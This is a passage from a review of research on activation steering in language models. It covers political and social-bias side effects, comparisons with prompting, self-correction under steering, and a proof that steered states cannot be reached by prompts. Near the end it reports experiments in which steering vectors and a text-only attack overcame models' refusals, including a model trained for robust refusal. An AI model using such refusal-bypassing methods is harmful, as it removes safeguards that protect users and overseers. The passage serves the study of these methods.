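The abortion feature does not seem to be active in text about immigration, but it affected answers on immigration about five times as much as the immigration feature did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the immigration feature responds to the narrow idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, which appears both in texts that assert it and in texts that reject it. Anthropic's researchers had chosen features by the texts that activate them, and they concluded that these texts need not match what the features do to the model's output.

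Steering also changed social bias, which the researchers measured with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature made the model more biased, despite the feature's label. The gender bias score rose by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent.

Two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias on all nine characteristics. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy somewhat. In many BBQ questions, the text does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. A feature that makes the model more likely to answer "unknown" would lower the bias score on those questions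 but cause mistakes on questions where the text does contain the answer.

A similar doubt applies to the political neutrality feature in the table. Turning it up raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent. With two options, an even split could mean that the model had become balanced or that it was choosing without regard to their content.

### Prompts spill over as well

Anthropic also tested whether prompts have such side effects. The researchers gave the unsteered model one of five short descriptions of its views on abortion, or one of five on immigration, and asked it the questions on both subjects. The table shows the results for the moderate descriptions, as percentages.

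| Prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generally supports abortion rights | 13 | 16 |
| Generally opposes abortion | 83 | 51 |
| Generally supports immigration | 30 | 4 |
| Cautious about immigration | 52 | 52 |

Switching from one abortion prompt to the other moved answers on abortion by 70 points and answers on immigration by 35, half as much. Steering the abortion feature moved answers on immigration 43 per cent as much as answers on abortion. With the most extreme abortion prompts, though, answers on immigration moved only 8 points. Durmus and colleagues conclude that prompting and feature steering both have unintended effects and that neither is clearly better.

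Whether such a spillover is an error depends on the purpose of the steering. Americans who oppose abortion are also more likely to want less immigration, so a simulation of abortion opponents would be less accurate if the model's views on immigration stayed at their default. For someone who wants to change only one opinion, the same spillover is an error. Comparing the spillover with the correlation in survey answers would show whether it is too large or too small for a simulation. Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison for persona prompts, but Anthropic's researchers did not make it for steering.

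### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Anthropic tested 29 features on five evaluations. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of many behaviours affected all the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness, initiative and refusal, in seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, emotional support, creative writing and safety. None of the groups covers politics.

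They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed their target behaviour (52, 52 and 47 in the three models). For each vector, they found the widest range of coefficients that did not make the text degenerate. They then generated answers to 96 prompts, with four samples at each of five strengths in that range. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

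To get the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$, they fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt, averaged the slopes, and multiplied the average by the width of the range:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Here $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope for prompt $p$, $P$ is the number of prompts and $w_i$ is the width of the range. An effect counted only if it passed a significance test corrected for the thousands of pairs tested.

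The change was significant in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, which shows that the side effects come from what the vectors contain rather than from disturbing the model in general.

A single dimension, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in the side effects of steering. Steering with a vector for initiative, for instance, also tends to produce longer explanations and less concise replies. Answer length explained at most 19 per cent of the individual effects, so length alone doesn't account for the pattern.

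A language model gave the scores. A second model from another company agreed closely (rank correlation of 0.93), but human ratings produced the same order on only four of the 15 behaviours the researchers checked. The count of side effects is therefore a more trustworthy measure of how much the text changed than of what people would notice.

### Why similar directions do not predict side effects

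In the two-dimensional example of ideology and formality, the size of the side effect depended on the angle between the two directions. By this rule, side effects are symmetric, so if steering towards conservatism makes text more formal, steering towards formality must also make it more conservative.

Ong and colleagues found that this rule often fails in real models. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects, and the best of five variants explained 23 per cent.

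The rule fails partly because the layers after the insertion transform the vector before it affects the text. Also, the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction in which a probe can best detect it, as the results on probes and differences of means have shown. Ong and colleagues allowed for both with the forecast

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $r_j$ is a probe for the other behaviour a few layers later, and $W$ is a matrix that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They learned $W$ and $r_j$ from ordinary text without steering.

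An invented case shows how the effects can have opposite signs even when the vectors do not overlap at all. Let uncertainty disclosure be $v_A = r_A = (1, 0)$ and thoroughness be $v_B = r_B = (0, 1)$, which are perpendicular, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $W v_A = (1, -0.5)$, so steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Similarly, $W v_B = (0.5, 1)$, so steering towards thoroughness raises disclosure by 0.5. A researcher who checked only the angle between the two vectors would expect neither side effect.

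The method got the direction of change right 68 to 78 per cent of the time for the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking side effects by size. The rank correlation between its forecasts and the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity and about 0.8 to 0.9 for a repeat of the measurement. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the behaviour affected, since some behaviours change easily whatever the researcher steers.

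A researcher could use a forecast of this kind to decide which behaviours to check before using a political vector. The check would still be necessary, because about a quarter to a third of even the confident forecasts were wrong. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for side effects not listed in advance. The method compares free text from the original and altered models on matched prompts, and tests statistically whether the differences are more than noise. The experiments on ideological vectors in open models did not include such a broad audit.

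### What a vector absorbs from its texts

Some overlap between behaviours comes from how the model represents them. According to *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), different behaviours share the same few directions inside a model, which explains why interventions on one category often affect another. This fits Ong and colleagues' estimate that the side effects they measured had only 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled the data.

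Other overlap comes from correlations in the texts used to make the vector, for instance if the conservative texts are angrier on average than the liberal ones. Such correlations are less likely when the prompts differ only in a politician's name, as Kim and colleagues' do.

The correlations can also come from the model's pre-training text, in which case prompts will trigger them too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked models to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality. The rewritten texts were also more formal, as difficult texts generally are. Larger and newer models did not have meaningfully lower steering error, so the problem may not be limited to small models.

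More carefully matched texts can keep some of these correlations out of the vector. For example, each conservative text and its liberal counterpart could make the same number of points on the same subject in the same tone. But matching cannot remove the model's own association between conservatism and, say, formality. Making the vector perpendicular to the unwanted property's direction is not enough either. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhandari and others in which personality traits still interfered with one another after the researchers had made their vectors perpendicular.

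### Twenty-three methods against a prompt

Prompts and vectors both have side effects, so the practical question is which causes fewer for the same result. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods included differences of means, linear probes, sparse autoencoder features, several kinds of trained intervention, fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt.

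Each method had to make the model express a given concept when answering ordinary instructions. The researchers took 500 concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and generated 72 pairs of texts for each, one text with the concept and one without. GPT-4o-mini scored the model's expression of the concept from 0 to 2. The researchers calculated side effects as the average loss on 11 measures, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

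In either model, no steering method balanced concept strength against side effects better than the stronger prompt baseline, which used a short instruction written for each concept by another language model. Some methods made the model express the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but always with larger side effects. The most effective one, A-PSR, steers at every layer with a trained direction whose strength varies from token to token. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a loss of 0.12 on the combined measure of side effects.

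The next table gives more detail for Gemma 2 2B. All scores run from 0 to 2, and the second figure in each cell is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept expression (English / other) | Loss of relevance (English / other) | Loss of fluency (English / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
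| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference-of-means steering, which many of the political and cultural experiments used, had a third of the prompt's effect and harmed fluency far more. With prompts in other languages, the concept appeared as strongly as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled. Steering with Gurgurov and colleagues' English political vectors likewise left many statements unanswered in Turkish and Romanian.

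Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering because researchers can adjust its strength gradually, which they can't do with a prompt. The prompts here also could not express a concept as strongly as A-PSR. The trained methods generally had better trade-offs than those that only average or decompose activations, so there may be room for improvement. Very weak steering sometimes improved the model's other scores. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from something in the vector rather than from just any small disturbance.

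The test also favors prompting, because chat models are trained to follow instructions and making an answer mention a concept is an easy instruction to follow. Prompted models do poorly at matching the opinions of a particular group, but this evaluation doesn't measure that. The concept score measures how far the output shifts, so a method could score well by producing caricatures.

### What too strong a push does

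In both Anthropic's study and this evaluation, side effects grew with the strength of the steering. Overlap alone would make them grow in proportion to the intended effect, so it doesn't fully explain why the model's ability fell sharply beyond a certain strength.

Part of it may be the length of the activation. For a vector $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert h + \alpha v\rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\alpha\, h\cdot v + \alpha^2}$$

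*A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the criticism that adding a vector can change an activation's length so much that it no longer resembles any activation the model normally produces. Adding a perpendicular vector 30 per cent as long as the activation (the top of the range that Tam used) lengthens the activation by only 4 per cent and turns it by 17 degrees. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation lengthens it by 41 per cent and turns it by 45 degrees.

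An activation may end up in an unusual place even if steering changes its length by only 4 per cent, because ordinary texts differ very little along any one direction. In Tam's follow-up experiment, the strongest push moved the activation 12 units along the partisan direction, about 70 times the gap between the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic one. The later layers had learned to process much smaller differences, and there is no reason to expect a shift 70 times the gap between the parties to be 70 times as partisan.

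Keeping the activation's length constant by rotating it towards the vector evidently does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested a method of this type, and it was among the untrained methods, which generally had worse trade-offs than prompting.

### Removing a behaviour from a fine-tuned model

Prompting may have less of an advantage when the aim is to remove something. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that simple prompts worked for adding a concept to a model's text but were not as good at removing one. Steering has done better at removing social bias. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight vectors for biases such as those about age, gender and race, and tuned each on BBQ. The vectors improved the BBQ score by 12.8 per cent on average, a second bias test by 8.3 per cent and a third, StereoSet,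 by 1 per cent, and did better than prompting in every case. As one would expect, the gains were smaller on the tests not used for tuning.

An improved bias score does not show which outputs the steering suppressed. Raedler, Li and colleagues found in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) that steering against stereotypes reduced stereotyped outputs in pre-trained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly reduced outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

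A summary score can improve even when steering doesn't reduce the number of stereotypes a model produces. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 40 with a stereotype, 40 with its opposite and 20 with something irrelevant. Stereotypes make up 50 per cent of the relevant completions. If steering turns all 20 irrelevant completions into the opposite of the stereotype, that share falls to 40 per cent, although the model still produces the stereotype 40 times.

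Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they spread out along fewer directions. Unrelated behaviours would then share directions, so steering one behaviour would affect more of the others. This is a hypothesis, and their comparison covered only social bias. If it is right, it matters for political steering, where nearly all experiments have used chat models. Macocco and colleagues found activation steering far less effective in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Researchers may compensate by raising the coefficient, which would also increase side effects.

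### When political views are the side effect

Steering a model for another purpose can also change its politics. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark first called SteeringControl, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward complying with harmful requests, hallucinating less (making fewer unsupported claims) or showing less social bias. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets, including one in which the model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion.

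They summarised the unintended changes as

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $D$ is the set of datasets that the steering did not target, and $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. The measure counts improvements as well as losses. A low value can hide a large change, since a shift of 20 points on one of 16 datasets gives an entanglement of only 5 if the others stay the same.

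Steering against hallucinations that contradict the text in the prompt made Gemma more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. The direction of the political shift therefore depended on the model and was not a general property of truthfulness. The shifts were especially large when the researchers left out a check for rejecting vectors that disturb ordinary answers too much.

Scores on reasoning tests hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, worsening by 76 per cent in the most extreme case. Goyal and Daumé also found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steered models kept most of their general abilities while related safety behaviour weakened. Tests of knowledge and reasoning, the usual check for harm from steering, therefore miss the behaviours most likely to change.

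Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the prompt resembles those it is meant for. For harmful requests, it worked as well as steering every prompt and had fewer side effects. It did poorly for social bias, probably because questions about bias look like ordinary questions, so the method added the vector too often. Political questions might be easier to recognise, but political assumptions also enter answers to questions that look neutral, such as Tam's about where to move. Even conditional steering against hallucination made Llama more openly biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

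Steering a model along emotion directions can also shift its political answers. Researchers have found such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found them similarly arranged from unpleasant to pleasant in two open models. In 2026 Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, added emotion vectors while models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that ranks parties by how closely their positions on policy statements match a voter's.

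In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right, but the ranking of the parties stayed essentially the same in all 84 steered conditions. This can happen because the ranking adds up many answers. If one party matches the model on ten more statements than another, changing three answers can reduce that lead by at most six. Auditors who checked only the model's preferred party would have found no effect, even though a user who asked about one policy could get a different answer.

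The result comes from only one model. Qwen 2.5 7B was locked into its answers on 89 per cent of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95 per cent, so steering could change almost nothing. It is not clear why emotions should affect policy answers. Angry or fearful texts may more often take right-wing positions on the subjects in the questionnaire. If so, a vector made from emotional texts would carry some of that association.

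Not every vector with a plausible link to politics changes a model's political answers. Hollbeck and colleagues made another vector for the contrast between following moral rules and judging by consequences. It changed Mistral's answers to moral dilemmas in the expected direction but did not affect its answers on either of two political tests.

### Models that correct themselves while being steered

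A model may also partly undo the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do things, such as organising a closet, and used a sparse autoencoder feature to steer each one towards an unrelated subject. They set the steering strength so that the first attempt at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

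In 3.8 per cent of its steered answers, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while the steering was still on. For instance, when asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions, the model began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did this in less than 1 per cent of answers. Without steering, no model did it in 7,892 trials.

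Much of this self-correction is a reaction to the text already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic beginning of an answer, it tried to correct itself 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time and nearly always succeeded. The steered model tried 2 to 3 per cent of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases, so steering makes correction harder.

The improvement after a correction is harder to explain, because the model might simply be continuing the relevant text it has already written. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model a relevant opening of the same length. Its answers improved, but they improved 2.1 times as much after the model's own corrections. The researchers also found 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8 to 2.8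 per cent, while removing random features did not reduce the number of attempts.

Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate of successful corrections to 14.8 per cent. The effect was larger in larger models.

McKenzie and colleagues steered towards irrelevant subjects, so their result may not apply to political steering, where a conservative answer about taxes is still on topic. They also counted only explicit corrections, and a model could drift back without one. The difference between the 70-billion-parameter model and the others could come from its size, its design or its training. Still, most political steering experiments used models in the size range where explicit corrections almost never happened. In a larger model, the same vector might have less effect on the text for reasons unrelated to whether the model represents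 conservative views.

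## Whether steering that works where prompting fails reveals a suppressed capability

Steering experiments can serve as evidence for a claim about training, namely that a model already knew how some group of people would answer and that post-training made it stop using that knowledge. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A good prompt fails to produce a group's perspective.
2. Adding a vector produces it.
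3. The vector is too simple to have supplied the content.
4. So the content was already in the model's weights, and training had suppressed it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give a general version of the idea in an early steering paper, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They suspect an "elicitation overhang", meaning that models have abilities and information that nobody yet knows how to draw out. Their examples are that a model scores higher on tests when it is asked to think step by step or shown correct answers to unrelated questions, though neither gives the model any information about the question at hand. Both examples are prompts, so they show that a poor prompt can hide an ability, which is a reason to check step 1 first.

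### How strong the prompts were

Many of the political experiments don't show whether prompting fails, because Kim and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues, and Tam did not ask an unsteered model to answer as a conservative or a liberal.

There is better evidence that ordinary persona prompts fail to match real groups. Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans are one example, and *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which chat models didn't match under-represented groups even when the prompt named the group. But the prompts in such studies are usually short, and a longer one can do much better.

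Cao and colleagues compared a short persona with SimVBG, which expands a respondent's profile into a life story. On the World Values Survey, the life story raised the share of individual answers that Llama 3.1 8B predicted correctly from 37.4 to 41.9 per cent. On SocioBench, a second survey dataset, it lowered that share from 34.6 to 31.1 per cent, slightly worse than using no persona. But in two of the three models tested, the life story gave the most realistic spread of answers on SocioBench, as measured by KL divergence, even compared with models that Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned on survey answers. The best prompt therefore depends on the survey and the measure, so the failure of one prompt does not show that prompting in general fails.

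### What the vector produced and what it brought along

Step 2 requires fidelity, meaning that the vector produces the group's perspective, but most of the experiments measured only displacement. Wang and colleagues' experiments with demographic vectors are the main exception, though random guessing would probably have scored better than their vectors on one group of questions.

A steering vector can hold a good deal of information, although its small size beside a model with billions of weights makes step 3 sound the safest. A vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and Gurgurov and colleagues added 128 numbers at each of 256 attention heads, or 32,768 in all. But a vector stays the same whatever the question is, so it can't contain a separate answer for each one.

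A constant push can still change answers in an uninteresting way, by making some words more likely everywhere. The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rows of the output matrix for two words $a$ and $b$, then adding $\alpha v$ there changes the gap between the two words' scores (before normalisation) by

$$\alpha\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot v$$

which does not depend on the prompt. A "conservative" vector that worked like this would put "taxpayers" and "radical" into every answer, and a judge who counted such words or reacted to them would rate the text as conservative. When a vector enters at a middle layer, part of it travels along the residual stream to the output in just this way, while later layers process the rest in light of the question.

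In some results, steering does more than make certain words likelier. The Political Compass includes some statements that a conservative would accept and others that a conservative would reject, so a vector that merely favoured "agree" could not have moved the English answers in Gurgurov and colleagues' study consistently to one side. Tam's model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" by citing a study from the Economic Policy Institute when steered left and one from the Cato Institute when steered right. The prompt mentioned neither organisation, so the model had evidently learned which side each think tank argues for, although the figures in the completions may be invented. This supports step 3 for a modest kind of content, the association between institutions and positions. It does not show that the model has learned what share of Republican voters opposes a higher minimum wage.

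Researchers can also introduce content without noticing when they tune the method on human data. For each of 13 attributes, Wang and colleagues compared 28 layers with the survey's own answers and chose one. Choosing one of 28 layers provides at most $\log_2 28 \approx 4.8$ bits of information, so all 13 choices provide at most about 62 bits. That is far too little to encode the answers to 259 questions, but enough to select settings that happen to fit those questions well.

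The noise that Wang and colleagues added has a similar problem. They set its standard deviation with the formula

$$\sigma = \max(0,\; 0.4 - \text{sensitivity})$$

where the sensitivity measures how far noise shifts a model's chosen options. They arrived at the formula after observing how the best noise level varied with the sensitivity of the models, and the best level was presumably the one that fitted human answers best. The spread of the simulated opinions then comes partly from a number fitted to the survey, and the model need not have known anything about how much people disagree.

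### Three senses of capability

Step 4 moves from a change in output to a claim about what the model "had", and that word covers three different things:

- Information is stored, in the sense that a researcher can read it from the activations.
- Some intervention can use the information to change what the model writes.
- Ordinary prompts could use it, without containing the answers themselves.

Information can be present and easy for a probe to read at a point where the model makes almost no use of it. The most accurate probe in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment read an attention head at layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and was right 90 per cent of the time. But when Kim and colleagues steered Llama 2 at heads that late, its essays did not change.

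The opposite inference is no more reliable, because a prompt can supply the content itself, as Bućan and colleagues' personas did. The third sense therefore has to exclude prompts that reveal the answers.

Calling a capability "suppressed" implies that an ordinary prompt would have elicited it before post-training and no longer does. But prompting could also fail because of pre-training, as a thought experiment by Turner and colleagues illustrates. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have everything it needs to write eloquent mathematics, but nothing in its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so an accurate imitator gives such text a low probability. Perhaps no prompt can elicit it, but steering might, by activating both abilities at once, even though the capability was never suppressed.

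Bućan and colleagues found that models were worse at personas that combined support for redistribution with traditional morality, a mixture that may also be less common in the training text. Adding an economic vector and a social vector together might produce such a voter more faithfully than a prompt does. If it did, post-training would be only one possible reason the prompt had failed, and the mixture's rarity in the training text would be another.

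Turner and colleagues also report a real case in which steering worked better than prompting in a model with no post-training. They tried to make the continuations of OPT, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, less toxic. The average toxicity score was 0.134 without intervention, 0.112 with a steering vector and 0.200 with prompting. The prompt's failure is not surprising, since base models are not trained to follow instructions. But the pattern in steps 1 and 2 still occurred in a model where the explanation in step 4 is impossible.

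### Why no prompt reaches a steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) address the third sense of capability with a recent proof in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of the space it maps into. The function here maps a prompt to the activation at a given layer and token position. They claim that steering, with probability one, produces activations that no prompt produces.

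The simplest part of the proof is a counting argument. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation. Because the space of activations is continuous, steering by a random direction and amount will almost surely produce an activation that no prompt can, just as a random number between 0 and 1 will almost surely not be a multiple of one thousandth.

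Researchers compute actual steering vectors from the same weights that produce the activations, rather than choosing them at random, so a steered activation might exactly match one that a prompt produces. This can happen when the vector comes from a single pair of prompts. If $v$ is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", adding $v$ to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love" exactly. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side of the difference of means.

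For everything else, Mishra and colleagues define a function that measures the mismatch between a steered state and a natural one:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - \tilde h_{s}(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $\tilde h_s$ is the steered activation on the original prompt $s$, and $h_{s'}$ is the ordinary activation on some other prompt $s'$. A match means that $g$ is zero. The proof then goes as follows:

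1. The function $g$ is real-analytic in the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. This holds because a transformer is built from operations that have this property, and a difference of means is a sum of its outputs.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $(\theta - 2)^2$ is zero only at $\theta = 2$, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely not be 2.
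3. It is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights where $g$ is not zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one for each kind of pair. If the two token positions differ, for instance, they set everything to zero except the weights that encode position, so that the activation only reports where the token is. If the prompts differ only in an earlier token, they build one attention head that looks back at it.
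4. Models start from random weights, which almost surely avoid a set with no volume. An earlier proof by Nikolaou and others shows that a finite number of training steps does not push them into one.

There are only countably many prompt pairs, and a countable union of sets with no volume also has no volume, which completes the argument. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token. The match almost surely breaks at the next token, so a prompt could not reproduce the steered model's activations through a whole answer.

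The assumptions are mild, with one exception. The proof requires that, on each side, there is no position where every prompt has the same token. This is strictly false for most sets of prompts for chat models, since a chat template puts the same markers around every prompt, although Mishra and colleagues consider it true of all practical sets. The conclusion probably still holds, because the assumption is needed only to construct the example weights in step 3, and other examples might also work. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

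### What happened in the experiments

Nobody can search all possible prompts, so Mishra and colleagues looked for matches in more limited ways. They used three small chat models (0.5 to 1.2 billion parameters) and two vectors, with ten test prompts for each vector. One vector changed whether the model refuses requests, and the other gave it an "evil" persona.

The researchers' first method recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, then repeats this at the next position. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, for all models and prompts. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the unsteered model gave its ordinary answer to it.

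This search assumes that the unknown prompt is as long as the original, so it could not have found a persona description placed before a question, the kind of prompt that matters for simulating groups. The second method partly addresses this limitation by placing up to 64 examples of steered behaviour before the test prompt. With 32 or more examples, the largest of the three models began to behave somewhat as if steered, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

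Optimised prompts did not reproduce the steered activations either. In one case, the prompt told the model to copy a steered answer word for word. The model did so, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones.

### What the proof undermines and what it leaves alone

The proof means that a researcher who has steered a model into some state can't conclude that a user could produce the same state with a prompt. The state may also never occur in the model's normal operation, so the model's behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally represents a conservative voter.

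A prompt may still produce the same behaviour as steering, because the theorem concerns only exact equality of activations. Nikolaou and others' result implies that two prompts that differ by a comma almost surely produce different activations, yet the model may answer both in the same words. The theorem also holds for any nonzero steering coefficient, including one too small to change the text. It does not limit how far the steered activations are from the nearest ones a prompt can produce. If prompts could reach every multiple of one thousandth, a random number would almost surely miss them all but would never be more than 0.0005 from the nearest. Mishra and colleagues leave the study of this distance to future work.

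Their own results on refusal show that a prompt can produce much the same behaviour as steering even when no prompt can reach the steered internal states. In five of six ordinary chat models, a simple text-only attack overcame refusals in at least 93 per cent of cases, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for steering. They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

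The seventh model is the most useful for the argument about suppression. It was a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to make its refusals more robust.

| | Text-only attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 99% |
| Same model after extra training | 0% | 91% |

Here the researchers can compare the model before and after a known round of training. Steering still worked after the text had stopped working, and the training is the obvious cause. "Suppressed" is therefore a fair word, at least with respect to that one kind of text. None of the experiments on political or demographic vectors has such a clean comparison. The behaviour here is also much simpler than a group's opinions, since the model only has to stop refusing.

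### Vectors that come from prompts

Many of the vectors come from prompts in the first place, including those for lawmakers and demographic groups. The country vectors of Veselovsky and colleagues are the simplest case, since each is the average change in activation when a statement such as "I live in Turkey" comes before a question. A line of algebra shows what such a vector does. If $c$ is the statement and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the questions, then adding $v$ with a coefficient of 1 gives

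$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h(q_i) + v\bigr) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(c + q_i)$$

Adding the vector moves the average activation at that layer, taken over the questions used to make the vector, exactly to where the prompt would have moved it. So prompting already produces the part of the state that the vector represents. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns individual activations.

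When such a vector does better than the prompt it came from, the reason must lie in how it is applied. A coefficient above 1 makes the prompt's effect stronger than the prompt itself could. Adding the vector at every token keeps the effect from fading over a long answer, which is how Wang and colleagues explain their results. Averaging also removes the quirks of individual prompts, such as a phrase that made the model cautious. In each case, the prompts evoke something that the model uses too little, so the vector's advantage doesn't require knowledge that prompts can't reach.

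This weakens the idea that the model had hidden knowledge, but it also counts against the idea that the model lacked the capability, since it must have represented something about the group for the vector to work. That representation may be a stereotype, and strengthening a stereotype does not make the simulation better.

Even when a vector is computed from real texts, such as tweets by members of Congress, the model reads those texts as it would read a prompt. The vector then carries information from thousands of labelled examples, while a persona prompt supplies only a word like "conservative". A fair comparison would use a prompt that includes a selection of the same texts.

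### Many vectors, one behaviour

Even a successful vector need not be the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never determine a steering vector uniquely. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha\, J v$$

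where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each output score is to each dimension of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same scores. Since any multiple of $v_0$ will do as well, infinitely many vectors fit the observed behaviour equally well.

The algebra is correct within the approximation, but the proof does not show that the same $v_0$ has no effect under any prompt. It needs to show this because $J$ changes with the prompt.

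Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. When they added random perpendicular vectors, classifier ratings of the output differed on average by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared a difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but led to similar ratings.

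That last result is suspicious, because partly opposite vectors should push sentiment in partly opposite directions unless most of each vector has no effect. Perhaps neither vector changed the ratings much.

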